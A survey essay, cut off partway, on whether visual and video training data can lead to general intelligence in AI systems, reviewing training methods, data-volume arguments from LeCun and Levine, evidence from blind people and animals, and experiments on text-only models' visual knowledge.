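# Whether visual and multimodal data will lead to general intelligence in AI systems, and the evidence so far

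## What is being asked, and how models are trained on images and video

Large language models are neural networks that learn by predicting text. Developers train them on trillions of words of web pages, books and computer code, and the resulting systems write software, prove theorems and answer questions in most fields of study. Many of them now accept images too, and some accept video, but most of what they are known for came from text and code. That is odd when one thinks about how people learn. A child spends years looking at things and handling them before reading a word, and text stays a small part of what an adult takes in. There is also more video than text. Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, cite an estimate that the world's video amounts to roughly 1,350 trillion tokens, about 2.6 times the indexed web. (A token is the unit a model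 reads or predicts: a piece of a word, or a small patch of an image turned into numbers.)

Yang, Walker and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Position: Video as the New Language for Real-World Decision Making* that text and video are both abundant online, yet language models had a large practical impact while video generation stayed mostly in media and entertainment. A year later, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine asked in the newsletter *Learning and Control* "why language models succeeded where video models failed".

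People draw opposite conclusions from this. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan et al., 2026) calls text a lossy compression of reality and compares language models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who can describe shadows on a wall but have never seen the objects that cast them. On that view, the successes so far came from a poor source of data, and a richer one is available. The Gradient's *AGI Is Not Multimodal* instead emphasizes that predicting text produced a deeply human-like understanding of the world in systems that had never observed it.

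Arguments on this subject tend to slide between three claims, and it helps to give them names.

The *visual-skill claim* is that training on images and video makes a model better at tasks that involve images and video. Researchers can easily test it by training one model with pictures and one without, then comparing their answers to questions about pictures. Hardly anyone disputes the claim in general, but people disagree about which data helps and how much of it a model needs.

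The *transfer claim* is that training on visual data also improves reasoning on tasks with no images. Researchers call this gain cross-modal transfer. Testing for it requires comparing two models on text-only questions. The models must differ only in their visual training data, which is hard to arrange.

The *necessity claim* is that general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of task, including ones unlike those trained on, requires visual data. No benefit from adding video can establish this, because plenty of things help without being necessary. A defender would have to find some ability that text-only models fail to acquire however much text and computation their developers add, and then show that it appears once visual data goes in. A single text-only system with general competence would refute the claim. (There is also a cheap way to make it true. If the list of tasks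 includes reading an X-ray, a model with no visual input fails by definition. The version worth arguing about concerns reasoning, planning and learning where no picture is involved.)

### Predicting text

A language model receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training compares those probabilities with the token that did come next. For a sequence $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the loss, which training tries to make small, is

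$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers (its parameters) and $x_{<i}$ for everything before token $i$. If the network gave the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6. After each batch of text an algorithm nudges the parameters in the direction that would have lowered the total. Papers often report perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 13 means the network is about as uncertain as a fair draw among 13 tokens, and lower is better.

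Predicting text can require reasoning. The training text contains worked sums, proofs and bug fixes, and a network can reliably predict the last line of an unfamiliar calculation only by getting the calculation right.

### Turning a picture into tokens

The transformer, the network design behind nearly all of these models, takes in a row of vectors (lists of numbers) and processes them the same way whatever their source. Researchers must therefore turn a picture into such a row. Tong and colleagues shrink each picture to 224 by 224 pixels and cut it into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. Each of the 256 patches is 14 by 14 pixels and holds 588 numbers (196 pixels times three colours).

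The simplest next step is to multiply each patch by a learned matrix and feed the result straight into the model. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this method. More often, developers pass the image through a vision encoder, a separate, previously trained network whose output vectors summarise what is in each part of the image. SigLIP, the encoder that appears repeatedly in this literature, learned from pairs of images and captions. Its training moves the vector for an image closer to the vector for its own caption and further from the vectors for other captions. Other encoders, such as DINOv2, learned from images alone.

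### Late fusion and native pretraining

*Should VLMs Be Pre-trained with Image Data?* (Keh, Mercat and colleagues, 2025) describes the recipe behind most vision-language models, which take in images and text and answer in text. Developers start with a finished language model and attach a pretrained vision encoder through a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's vectors to the size the language model accepts. They then train the joined system on images with text, and finally fine-tune it on instructions. Keh and colleagues built a version with a 400-million-parameter SigLIP encoder and a 1.4-billion-parameter language model. Flamingo, Qwen-VL and PaliGemma all came from variants of this recipe. The approach is called late fusion, and its great advantage is that developers can reuse an existing language model.

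Native multimodal pretraining trains one model from scratch on text and visual data together. It costs far more than late fusion, which adds vision to an already trained language model, but it makes it much easier to study what a model learns from visual data. Tong and colleagues stress that in a late-fusion model, this is very hard to separate from what the language model had already learned.

Papers use these labels loosely. *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) calls its system a native multimodal model, but training began from a nearly finished checkpoint of Kimi K2, a language model trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, with an encoder derived from SigLIP attached. The combined model was then trained on a further 15 trillion tokens of mixed text and vision. By the definitions above, that is late fusion with a very long joint phase. The term "from scratch" also often applies only to the language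 model. The "early fusion" runs in *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) do mix in images from the first training step, but they too start with a pretrained encoder.

### What the model has to predict

With text there is an obvious thing to predict. With images there are several, and the choice affects what a model could possibly learn.

The most common training target is text about the image. The model receives visual tokens as context, and the loss is computed only on the text. The model is never trained to predict any part of the image itself, so it learns to use the image only where that helps it predict the text.

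A model can also predict the picture itself. One method converts patches into entries from a fixed codebook, a sort of vocabulary for images, after which the ordinary next-token loss applies. *NextFlow* (2026) adapts an existing vision-language model in this way, adding image codes to its vocabulary along with markers for where an image begins and ends. The other method keeps continuous numbers and uses diffusion, or its close relative flow matching. In the version that Tong and colleagues use, training takes a clean image $z_0$ and some random noise $\epsilon$ of the same shape, picks a random $t$ between 0 and 1, and blends them: $z_t = (1-t)\epsilon + t z_0$. The network receives the blend and has to predict the direction that leads from the noise to the image, which is $z_0 - \epsilon$. The loss is the squared error:

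$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}_{t, z_0, \epsilon}\left[\lVert v_\theta(z_t, t, \text{context}) - (z_0 - \epsilon) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

When $t$ is near 0, the blend is almost pure noise, so the network can only infer what the image should be from context, such as earlier frames or a caption. When $t$ is near 1, it mostly has to remove the little noise that remains. To generate a picture, the trained model starts from noise and takes 25 small steps in the directions it predicts. The full training loss is the text loss plus three times the flow loss.

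Predicting every pixel has a drawback. Nobody can foresee exactly how a leaf will flutter, and a pixel loss penalises the network for it anyway. Hence the third target, which is a prediction of features: the vectors an encoder produces, which keep the gist of a patch and drop much of the detail. Hwang and colleagues feed encoded video frames to a language model and have it produce a guess $\hat{v}$ at the next visual token $v$. Their loss is the cosine distance,

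$$1 - \frac{\hat{v}^\top v}{\lVert \hat{v} \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

which is zero when the two vectors point the same way. They also stop the training signal from flowing through $v$, so that the network cannot lower its loss by dragging the target towards the guess.

Predicting pictures and predicting features can overlap. In the default set-up of Tong and colleagues, $z_0$ is a grid of SigLIP 2 features, and a separate decoder turns the model's output back into pixels.

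### Kinds of visual data, and one clip followed through

Captioned images are the main training data. Web captions are mostly alt text, a few words that a page's author attached to a picture. Interleaved data consists of whole web pages with the images left in place, which gives more context. *LAION-BVD* (2026), which presents an open collection of 13 million hours of video, notes that the link between a picture and the words beside it is often weaker in interleaved data.

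Interleaved pages and caption data behave very differently in training. Liew and colleagues estimated how much plain text helps a 300-million-parameter model predict each. One token of plain text was worth 1.34 tokens of interleaved data for predicting interleaved pages, but only 0.013 tokens of caption data for predicting captions.

Raw video comes with no text. Video with recorded actions also includes a log of what the robot or camera operator did at each moment, and it is the natural training data for world models. These models predict the next state of an environment from its current state and, usually, an action.

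The table shows roughly what different training recipes do with a ten-second clip in which a hand pushes a mug off a table, captioned "A hand pushes a mug off a table and it breaks" (about 12 tokens). The frame rates and tokens per frame come from the papers, except in the second row, which uses the third row's settings.

| Route | Visual tokens | What the loss counts |
|---|---|---|
| One frame and the caption, as in Keh and colleagues | 729 | about 12 caption tokens |
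| Ten frames, with the caption as target | 2,560 | about 12 caption tokens |
| Ten frames, no caption, flow matching, as in Tong and colleagues | 2,560 | all 2,560 visual tokens |
| Two frames, no caption, feature prediction, as in Hwang and colleagues | about 1,150 | nearly all of them |
| Four frames, an action in words, then one resulting frame, as in Tong and colleagues | 1,280 | the 256 tokens of the last frame |

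If the frame appeared on a web page about pottery instead, the loss would measure how well the model predicts several hundred words, few of which depend on the frame.

With ten frames and a caption, more than 99 percent of the positions carry no loss, so the model does a great deal of computation for only a dozen scored predictions. Those dozen caption tokens do describe what matters in the clip, though. With visual targets, the loss covers everything in the frames, and most of what they show is tabletop.

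Sampling frames from a video also removes much of its motion. A mug takes about 0.4 seconds to fall from a table. Tong and colleagues sample one frame per second and Hwang and colleagues one every five seconds, so the fall will usually happen between frames, and the model gets an image of the mug followed by one of pieces on the floor. The frame rate therefore matters when judging claims that video teaches physics. Kimi K2.5 takes frames in groups of up to four and averages the patches within each group, which reduces the number of tokens but loses some more detail.

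### Two traps in reading the results

A model trained on text and video might beat a text-only model on text questions. Whether that confirms the transfer claim depends on what the experimenters kept the same between the two models.

Tong and colleagues compare a model trained on 520 billion tokens of text with models trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. Matching the amount of text is a sensible way to test whether images interfere with language. But the usual estimate of training computation is $C = 6ND$, where $N$ is the number of parameters used for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens, so the second group of models received about twice the computation. If the multimodal models only match the text-only model on text, then doubling the text instead might have produced a better model than either, assuming enough good text was available.

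In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu and colleagues measured the gap by adding multimodal tokens equal to 10, 20 and 30 percent of the text, which raises computation by the same percentages. Their fitted curves imply that a mixed model needs about 4.7, 9.8 and 16.9 percent more computation, respectively, than a text-only model to reach the same text loss. The added computation is more than enough to meet this requirement, provided the model's size can be changed. So multimodal data looks harmless when it is added on top of the text, but in the same runs, mixed models appear to need 5 to 17 percent more computation when compared with text-only models by total computation.

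Other designs bias the comparison in other ways. Keh and colleagues fix the image-text stage at 28 billion tokens, so each image token replaces a text token, which puts images at a disadvantage. The baseline in Hwang and colleagues skips the video stage and gets no other training in its place, which favors video.

The cleanest control so far comes from Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *More Than Seeing*. They train pairs of models on identical text in an identical order, and in one of each pair they replace every image patch with the same blank padding vector. Sequence length and computation stay equal, and only the visual content differs. That separates the visual-skill claim from the transfer claim very neatly: real images lowered the loss on text that accompanies pictures, by a margin that grew with computation, and left the loss on plain text almost exactly where it was. (Loss is not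 the same thing as reasoning, and the same pairs of models do differ on some spatial problems posed in words.)

A second trap is to overlook how the encoder was trained. SigLIP learned from captioned images, so its vectors already reflect distinctions that people make in language. Hwang and colleagues train on "raw video, with no captions", but they process that video with an encoder trained on many captions, as do Tong and colleagues in their default runs. A gain from such a run might come from the video or from what the encoder learned from language. Tong and colleagues also tried encoders trained without text, and raw pixels with no encoder. Text perplexity hardly changed, and was lowest with raw pixels. Raw pixels did worse than SigLIP 2 features at answering questions about images, though by a smaller margin than at generating pictures.

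## The case for visual data, and the claim that vision is a weak modality

Controlled comparisons of models with and without images are recent, and people argued for visual data long before them. The best-known argument uses only simple multiplication.

### A four-year-old and a language model

The argument comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, and has since founded a company to build world models. In a Harvard lecture in March 2024, LeCun (2024) compared the number of bytes of text a large language model trains on with the number that reach a child's brain through the eyes in the first four years of life. LeCun (2025) repeated the comparison with different inputs in September 2025.

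| | March 2024 | September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 10 trillion | 30 trillion |
| Bytes per token | 2 | 3 |
| **Text, in bytes** | 2.0 × 10¹³ | 9.0 × 10¹³ |
| Waking hours by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic-nerve fibres | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per second per fibre | 10 | 1 |
| **Vision, in bytes** | 1.15 × 10¹⁵ | 1.15 × 10¹⁴ |
| Vision divided by text | 58 | 1.3 |

The child's total in the right-hand column is 16,000 hours, times 3,600 seconds, times 2 million fibres, times one byte.

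LeCun's 2024 comparison of the data reaching a young child and a language model put the child more than 50 times ahead. His 2025 version put the two nearly level, chiefly because he cut the rate per optic nerve fibre by a factor of ten. The lower rate is probably more accurate. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), a review of how language affects perception and thought, cites recordings from guinea-pig retinas that scale up to about 10 million bits per second for a human eye. With a million fibres per eye, that is 10 bits, or 1.25 bytes, per fibre per second. The same review still repeats LeCun's earlier fifty-fold comparison. LeCun now claims only rough parity, with about 10¹⁴ bytes on each side, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

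The parity is still striking, but it is hard to draw conclusions from it because byte counts include repetition, and much of what the optic nerve carries is repetition. A child who stares at a bedroom wall for one minute takes in 120 million bytes by this count. LeCun accepts that visual data is redundant but argues that it is still dense with information about how the world works.

A lack of video can't be the obstacle either. LeCun notes in his slides that people upload about 16,000 hours of video, roughly a four-year-old's waking life, to YouTube every 30 minutes. The open collection *LAION-BVD* holds 13 million hours, about 800 times as much. If quantity were enough, someone would already have trained a model on video that matched a four-year-old's abilities. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun recalls working on video prediction for at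 least ten years before language models took off, in the belief that "if we can do video, we can do everything", and concedes that learning from video turned out to be much harder than learning from text.

The comparison between people and large language models works better with words than with bytes. Xie and Alanwar report that a person has taken in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20, which is three to five orders of magnitude fewer than a large language model gets. Something other than the quantity of language must therefore account for much of what people learn. Candidates include sight, the other senses, the chance to act and see what happens, and a brain already shaped by evolution. The gap is a good reason to look beyond text, but not a reason to pick vision in particular.

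### How much video there is

The other quantitative argument for visual data is that the supply of text is limited. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, adjusted for low-quality pages and for training on the same text more than once. Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. If that continued, developers would use up the stock between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028. The 30 trillion tokens on LeCun's 2025 slide are a tenth of the stock, and at that growth rate a training set of that size would grow to match the full stock in about two and a half years.

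Hwang and colleagues open their case for raw video with this worry, then cite the same work's estimate of 1,350 trillion tokens of video, 2.6 times the 510 trillion of the indexed web. That estimate is much less certain than it looks. Villalobos and colleagues started from YouTube, where people upload more than 500 hours of video a minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. They counted each second of video as one image and each image as 30 text tokens. They chose 30 because it is roughly the geometric mean of an earlier estimate, that an image holds at least as much information as three text tokens, and the hundreds of tokens that image encoders use. They then took ten years of uploads and assumed that YouTube, with 7 percent of internet traffic, also holds 7 percent of all video.

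Those inputs actually give about 4,000 trillion tokens; getting 1,350 trillion requires 10 tokens a second. At 3 tokens a second, the world's video comes to about 400 trillion tokens, less than the indexed web. At one frame a second, with the 256 tokens that Tong and colleagues use for each frame, it comes to about 35,000 trillion. It seems best to read the estimate as roughly the amount of text on the web, give or take a factor of ten or more.

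Villalobos and colleagues thought images and video were too scarce to change the forecast much, which is nearly the opposite of the conclusion their number now supports. Adding 2.6 webs' worth of video to one web of text gives 3.6 times as much data, but that lasts only about a year and a half longer when demand grows 2.4-fold a year. They were encouraged, however, by how easily the supply could grow. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded nonstop for a year, they would produce roughly a thousand times the video now online. Text is harder to scale up, since ten million people typing for eight hours a day would produce about 70 trillion words in a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

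A shortage of text gives developers a reason to hope that video can substitute for it. That depends on what a model learns from video.

### What words leave out

Yang and colleagues argue that video captures important information about the physical world that is difficult to express in language. The blog essay *The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* illustrates this difficulty by pairing a photograph of a small boat between two steep cliffs with a careful description of more than 90 words. The description still lacks the pattern of the ripples and the shape of the rocks, and nobody could redraw the scene accurately from it.

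Text also leaves out much about space, physics and cause. "The cup is beside the plate" omits the distance and the angle, which a robot needs. People rarely write down that a mug pushed off a table will fall, or how fast, because readers already know. Putting something into words can even damage the memory of it. Xie and Alanwar describe experiments in which people watched a video and then tried to pick a face out of a line-up. Those who first wrote a description of the face did worse, by 4 percentage points if they wrote it immediately (31 laboratories) and by 16 points if they wrote it after a 20-minute delay (22 laboratories).

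Infants learn a good deal of physics without words. LeCun often uses the example of gravity. Between the ages of six and ten months, babies typically learn that unsupported objects fall. During that period, a baby in a highchair will throw toys on the floor one after another and watch them drop.

This example supports a slightly different claim from LeCun's data-volume argument, because the baby is throwing the toys as well as watching them. Recorded video shows the order of events but not what would have happened otherwise, so a film of people opening umbrellas just before a downpour is consistent with more than one causal explanation. A learner can still learn a lot by watching (astronomers cannot move planets, as LeCun notes), but there is a stronger case for acting than for watching as a way to learn cause and effect.

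Text also contains more information about the physical world than one might think. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, written for The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel discusses the sentence "The fridge is in the apple". A person rejects it by thinking about sizes, but a model that has read enough could reject it just by learning which nouns go before and after "is in", with no notion of size. Spiegel means this as a criticism, since the model would get the right answer for the wrong reason. But the example also shows that a model without physical experience can still answer correctly, at least on questions of a familiar kind.

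So the argument from content is convincing for tasks that depend on exact shapes, distances and forces, but it is weaker for the transfer claim. When someone poses a problem in words, the relevant facts are either in the question or in background knowledge, much of which is in text.

### Most of a picture is irrelevant detail

Some people suspect that vision is a weak modality for learning general intelligence, meaning that a model learns little of general use from each hour of video, however many hours there are. Several of the people who have made arguments for this are enthusiastic about cameras. Levine, who co-founded a robotics company, gave one of the clearest arguments in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*. Levine imagined pointing a camera out of the window and trying to predict everything that will happen.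 You could study how people behave in crowds to predict the pedestrians, but you could also study ice particles to predict the clouds, and spend decades on that without ever getting to the pedestrians. Levine said that text has "already been abstracted into those bits that we as humans care about".

A single colour frame of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels at three bytes each, or 150,528 bytes. That is about 3,300 times the size of the caption "A hand pushes a mug off a table and it breaks", which is 45 bytes.

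Raw bytes exaggerate the gap, since pictures compress. Xie and Alanwar cite work that used a language model, trained mainly on text, as a compressor. The better it predicted the next byte of an image, the fewer bytes it needed to store. It shrank image patches to 43.4 percent of their size, against 58.5 percent for the PNG format. At that rate, our frame still needs about 65,000 bytes. They also cite a system that stores only a caption and a very coarse code for the image and has a generative model fill in the rest. It produces realistic pictures from 0.003 bits per pixel, or 19 bytes for this frame. The result would be a plausible picture of a mug breaking, but with the wrong wood grain and shadows. Nearly all of the 65,000 bytes therefore encode details like these, and a model that has to predict every pixel gets most of its training signal from them.

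LeCun also argues that a language model can score every possible next token, but there are too many possible next frames to list. If a model has to make a single guess and is trained to minimize squared error, its best guess is the average of the possible outcomes. For a pixel that is equally likely to be black (0) or white (255), that average is 127.5, a mid-grey that is sure to be wrong, and a whole frame of such guesses is a blur. Diffusion models avoid the blur by producing one possible outcome at a time, though they still have to learn all the detail.

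LeCun and Levine themselves offer two replies. LeCun would leave out the unpredictable detail by having the model predict an abstract summary of the next frame instead of the frame itself. (The feature prediction described earlier is one version of this.) Physicists similarly use the gas law $PV = nRT$ to predict the pressure of a gas while ignoring the position and speed of every molecule. LeCun's approach deals with the ice particles, but it is less clear that it finds what matters, because being predictable is different from being important. An empty tabletop is perfectly predictable, yet a model learns very little from it. What a pedestrian will do next is worth a lot of effort to predict, even though it is hard.

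Levine replies that a robot's task determines what is worth looking at. People also work this way, and can miss things in plain view that have nothing to do with their task. A year of watching assorted sport on television does little to prepare someone to play tennis unless they know beforehand that they will have to play, and so know what to look for. This seems right, but it is a sizeable concession, because most internet video comes with no task attached, and on Levine's account a model needs experience of acting before it can make good use of that video.

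### Text as a record of thinking

Levine made a different argument in June 2025, in the essay *Language Models in Plato's Cave*. Language models learn from text in which people have recorded what they worked out by looking at the world. Levine argues that this could explain why a simple training method yields a system that does many of the things a mind does, even if the method doesn't resemble the way people learn. Training on text is then a very indirect way of "scanning human brains to construct a crude copy of human cognitive processes". On this account, video models lag because they start from scenes, as infants do, and would have to learn how to get from scenes to concepts, which people have already done for language models.

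A model that learns to predict the text of a worked sum practises the reasoning in it. It would get less of that practice from predicting a video of the author writing out the same sum, because the video mostly shows a person sitting at a desk.

In the interview, Patel told Levine about a related claim from a Google DeepMind researcher who works on video and audio. The researcher had said that text enters a model at a high level of meaning while images and video enter as compressed pixels, so what the model learns from one does not carry over to the other. This is an argument against the transfer claim specifically, and Levine agreed that it gets at the core of a long-running problem. Xie and Alanwar cite some evidence on the other side. They point to findings that vision models and language models become more alike in which inputs they represent as similar as they get larger, and that the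 middle layers of language models put inputs with the same meaning close together even when they come from different modalities. But a model can represent two kinds of data close together without either kind improving its reasoning about the other.

One objection to Levine is that video also records thinking. People film lectures and repairs, and a film of someone mending a bicycle shows them carrying out a plan, including the parts that nobody would bother to write down. But people do much of the explaining in such videos aloud. Villalobos and colleagues note in a footnote that the useful information in video may be overwhelmingly in the speech, which amounts to at most four or five tokens a second. To the extent that they are right, a transcript would be nearly as useful as the video.

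Levine's argument also raises a problem for training on text, because a copy of finished thoughts is not the ability that produced them. Spiegel argues that people spent hundreds of thousands of years refining their concepts, that models train only on the end result, and that forming new concepts from experience is a large part of general intelligence. But models clearly do more than repeat what they have read. Levine's own example is a recipe written in the International Phonetic Alphabet. People use that alphabet almost exclusively to show how single words sound, so the training data is unlikely to contain any recipes written in it, yet a model will write one when asked.

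### Blind people and sharp-eyed animals

People blind from birth have the full range of human intelligence. If sight were necessary for general intelligence in people, they would not.

People born blind know most of what sighted people know about how things look. In the studies that Xie and Alanwar review, the two groups largely agreed about the shape, texture and size of animals, and disagreed most about colour. Blind and sighted adults also gave the same kinds of explanation for why objects have their colours. Much of this knowledge must come from language, and the review reports that a statistical model trained only on text also recovers part of it.

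The obvious reply is that blind people still experience the world through touch, hearing and movement, for example by picking up a mug and dropping it. According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun has said that blind children get through touch what others get through sight. In one experiment, blind volunteers learned to "see" with a camera whose image was projected onto the skin of their backs. The evidence from blind people is therefore about learning without one sense, whereas a text-only model has no senses.

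This is a good reply, but it weakens the data-volume argument. Xie and Alanwar reproduce a table of rough estimates from the 1980s that puts touch at a million bits per second, hearing and smell at 100,000 each, and taste at 1,000. They warn that no modern estimate exists for touch as a whole. Over 16,000 waking hours, these senses add up to about 9 × 10¹² bytes, a tenth of the text in LeCun's 2025 comparison. A blind four-year-old has therefore received far less data than a language model but is still, by LeCun's standards, far ahead of it in understanding the physical world. The number of bytes therefore doesn't explain the difference.

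Another reply is that blind people inherit brains that evolved in sighted ancestors, so some of what vision teaches about objects and space may be innate, whereas a neural network starts with random weights. It is unclear how strong this argument is. In people born blind, parts of the cortex that normally handle vision respond to sentences instead, which suggests that the wiring is not very specific to sight.

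Excellent eyesight does not give animals general intelligence of the human kind. Macaques and pigeons both see well, but neither can do algebra. Visual areas take up 52 percent of a macaque's cortex, compared with 27 percent of a human's. Pigeons can learn to distinguish photographs that include a person from those that don't, and they apply the distinction to new pictures.

Supporters of visual data think this argument greatly underrates animals. LeCun often says that a house cat can plan complex actions that no machine can. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist, cites how quickly and robustly young children and animals learn without language as a sign that there is far more to intelligence than language. Part of the disagreement is over what "general intelligence" means. LeCun denies that human intelligence is general at all, and is aiming for the kind of intelligence that people and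 animals share. A cat is an impressive example of that kind, but it is also evidence that sight and movement are not enough for competence across many kinds of task, including mathematics and law.

In some cases, limited language comes with difficulties in reasoning, while blindness mostly limits knowledge about colour. Deaf children created Nicaraguan Sign Language at a newly expanded school, and those who learned it before it had fully developed do worse as adults than later signers on tests of whether they understand that someone else holds a false belief. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people whose language has no exact number words, can match even large sets of objects one to one without error, but fail when they have to remember the quantity. But people who lose their language to brain damage as adults can often still do arithmetic and algebra, so language may matter more for building certain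 abilities than for using them afterwards. Lupyan and colleagues (2026) take the success of networks trained on large amounts of text as evidence that language helps build such abilities, and suggest that it may be a key ingredient in human-like intelligence.

This evidence counts against the claim that general intelligence requires sight. It leaves open whether a system could do without any contact with the world, since no human has ever been in that position.

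### Interaction first, or text last

Spiegel argues that neither text alone nor a language model with images and actions added will lead to general intelligence. On Spiegel's definition, general intelligence includes solving physical problems, such as untying a knot or repairing a car, which can't be done by manipulating symbols. Adding modalities falls short because developers usually train a separate network for each one and then map everything into a shared vector space. A picture has many correct captions and an instruction many correct executions, so forcing matching pairs together loses information. Later methods are less strict about this, but they still rely on a separate decoder for each modality to fill in the details. The meaning of a vector then depends on which decoder processes it, and the model may not have one coherent concept behind its words and its pictures. Spiegel also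 considers the division into modalities artificial, since people see the text on a road sign, for example.

Spiegel would start with a system that uses the same machinery to perceive and act, and let specialised processing for words or images emerge as it interacts with its surroundings. Spiegel acknowledges that this approach is less efficient and may not be commercially viable.

An experiment by Xie and Alanwar bears on the worry about joining. They tested robot policies, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In scenes where only the instruction identified the task, one policy carried it out 97 percent of the time. In scenes where the layout also identified the task, the policy followed a changed instruction 0 percent of the time, because it had learned to rely on the layout instead of the instruction. The reverse also happened. When the researchers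 added a visual tag that identified the task in every training frame, the model never learned to use it, because the instruction already identified the task. A model given two streams of data may therefore not learn from both. However, a second policy obeyed the changed instruction in 28 percent of the same trials, so the training recipe matters, and this looks more like a problem to fix than proof that joining must fail. Spiegel's complaint about separate networks is also weaker against native pretraining on raw patches than against late fusion.

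*The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text* predicts that in five to ten years the most powerful multimodal systems will learn from video and audio, and text will remain as a convenience for human users. Adding images to language models was supposed to improve their reasoning in text, but the essay says this "has not been observed at all". That is now slightly too strong, since the paired models in *More Than Seeing* differed on some spatial problems posed in words. The essay attributes the lack of improvement to poor alignment between images and text, because a caption keeps only a few facts about an image. Sound and video align without anyone's help, since a slamming door is heard at the moment it is seen.

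That reasonably explains why sound and vision should help each other, but not where abstract reasoning would come from. If the models would learn it by listening to people talk, they would still be learning from language, in a less convenient form than text. Levine's argument would then apply to the speech, and the case for learning from images would be no stronger.

### The theorems of 2026

In an April 2026 lecture, LeCun said that today's systems manipulate language and "fool us into thinking they are smart" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous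 problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). In October 2026, OpenAI had published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus (*Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). The result implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which concerns how little room one needs to turn a needle.

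Systems built around language can therefore do original mathematics at the highest level. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they only imitate the surface of reasoning. It also weakens one reading of Levine's argument, that a copy of human thought stays within what people have already thought, because there was no proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. The Kakeya problem sounds like it requires good spatial intuition, but nobody can visualize the needle in more than three dimensions. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

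Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a computer can check whether a proof is correct. A model can therefore generate attempts and learn from those that pass, without more human text. LeCun makes this point about proofs and programs. Villalobos and colleagues also identified mathematics, programming and games as areas where AI-generated data looked promising, so a shortage of human text may slow progress less there than elsewhere. Computers have no comparable way to check whether a robot has tidied a kitchen sensibly.

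The proofs also don't contradict the point LeCun and Spiegel care about most. In a 2025 slide, LeCun already listed passing the bar exam and proving theorems among the things AI systems can do, and asked where the domestic robots were. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox: tasks that people find hard, such as calculus, are often easy for machines, while tasks that people find easy, such as picking things up, are hard for them. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is very different from untying a knot, and Spiegel would say that a Lean proof belongs entirely to the world of symbols.

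The proofs do not show whether visual data contributed. Claude and OpenAI's models accept images as well as text, so they have had some visual training, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has disclosed what share of the training data was visual. A defender of the transfer claim could say that the images helped with the mathematics, while a sceptic could say that the same models would have found the same proofs without them. The evidence is consistent with both views, because neither company has published results for an otherwise identical model trained without images.

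## What language models know about the visual world before they see it

Outside researchers can train a model on text alone, then measure how much it has learned about how things look and how much that helps once they give it images. They cannot retrain Claude without images to check whether it still proves theorems.

Text-only models can draw by writing code. In *A Vision Check-up for Language Models*, Sharma, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and a version of GPT-4 without image input to write programs that draw shapes, objects and whole scenes. The results included a row of bicycles and a car-shaped birthday cake. Quality fell as scenes became more complex. The drawings mostly lacked texture, objects that should touch often didn't, and every model had trouble drawing digits.

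The same models were much worse at recognizing drawings. People sketched objects and scenes in an interface that recorded their strokes as code, and a model had to pick the right description from five. Guessing would score 20 percent, and GPT-4 got 23 percent for objects and 21 percent for scenes. GPT-3.5 had the best result, 38 percent on scenes. Models tended to fail on unusual depictions, which suggests they had learned what a typical bicycle looks like better than how lines and circles combine to form a bicycle.

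Sharma and colleagues also blended 80,000 of the drawings into 1.3 million images and trained a vision network on them without labels. They then froze the network and trained one final layer to sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. It got 36 percent right, compared with 4 percent for a network with random weights and 56 percent for one trained on real photographs. This is impressive for drawings by models that had never seen an image, but a network trained on abstract, texture-rich images from human-written programs reached 45 percent. Adding the models' drawings to those images raised the score by only about one point. Much of the network's performance therefore came from training on structured images of any sort, so the drawings themselves are better evidence of the models' visual knowledge than the network's score is.

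### Changing the text and keeping the images fixed

GPT-4 had already been trained, so nobody could trace what it knew about bicycles to any particular text. For *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), Han, Tong and colleagues trained their own language models, varying the text between them, and then gave them the same visual training. Most of the models had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens of text.

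They varied the text in three main ways:

- Models of five sizes, from 340 million to 13 billion parameters, read up to 100 billion tokens of web pages.
- Sixteen models each read a single kind of text, such as code, law, literature or writing about food.
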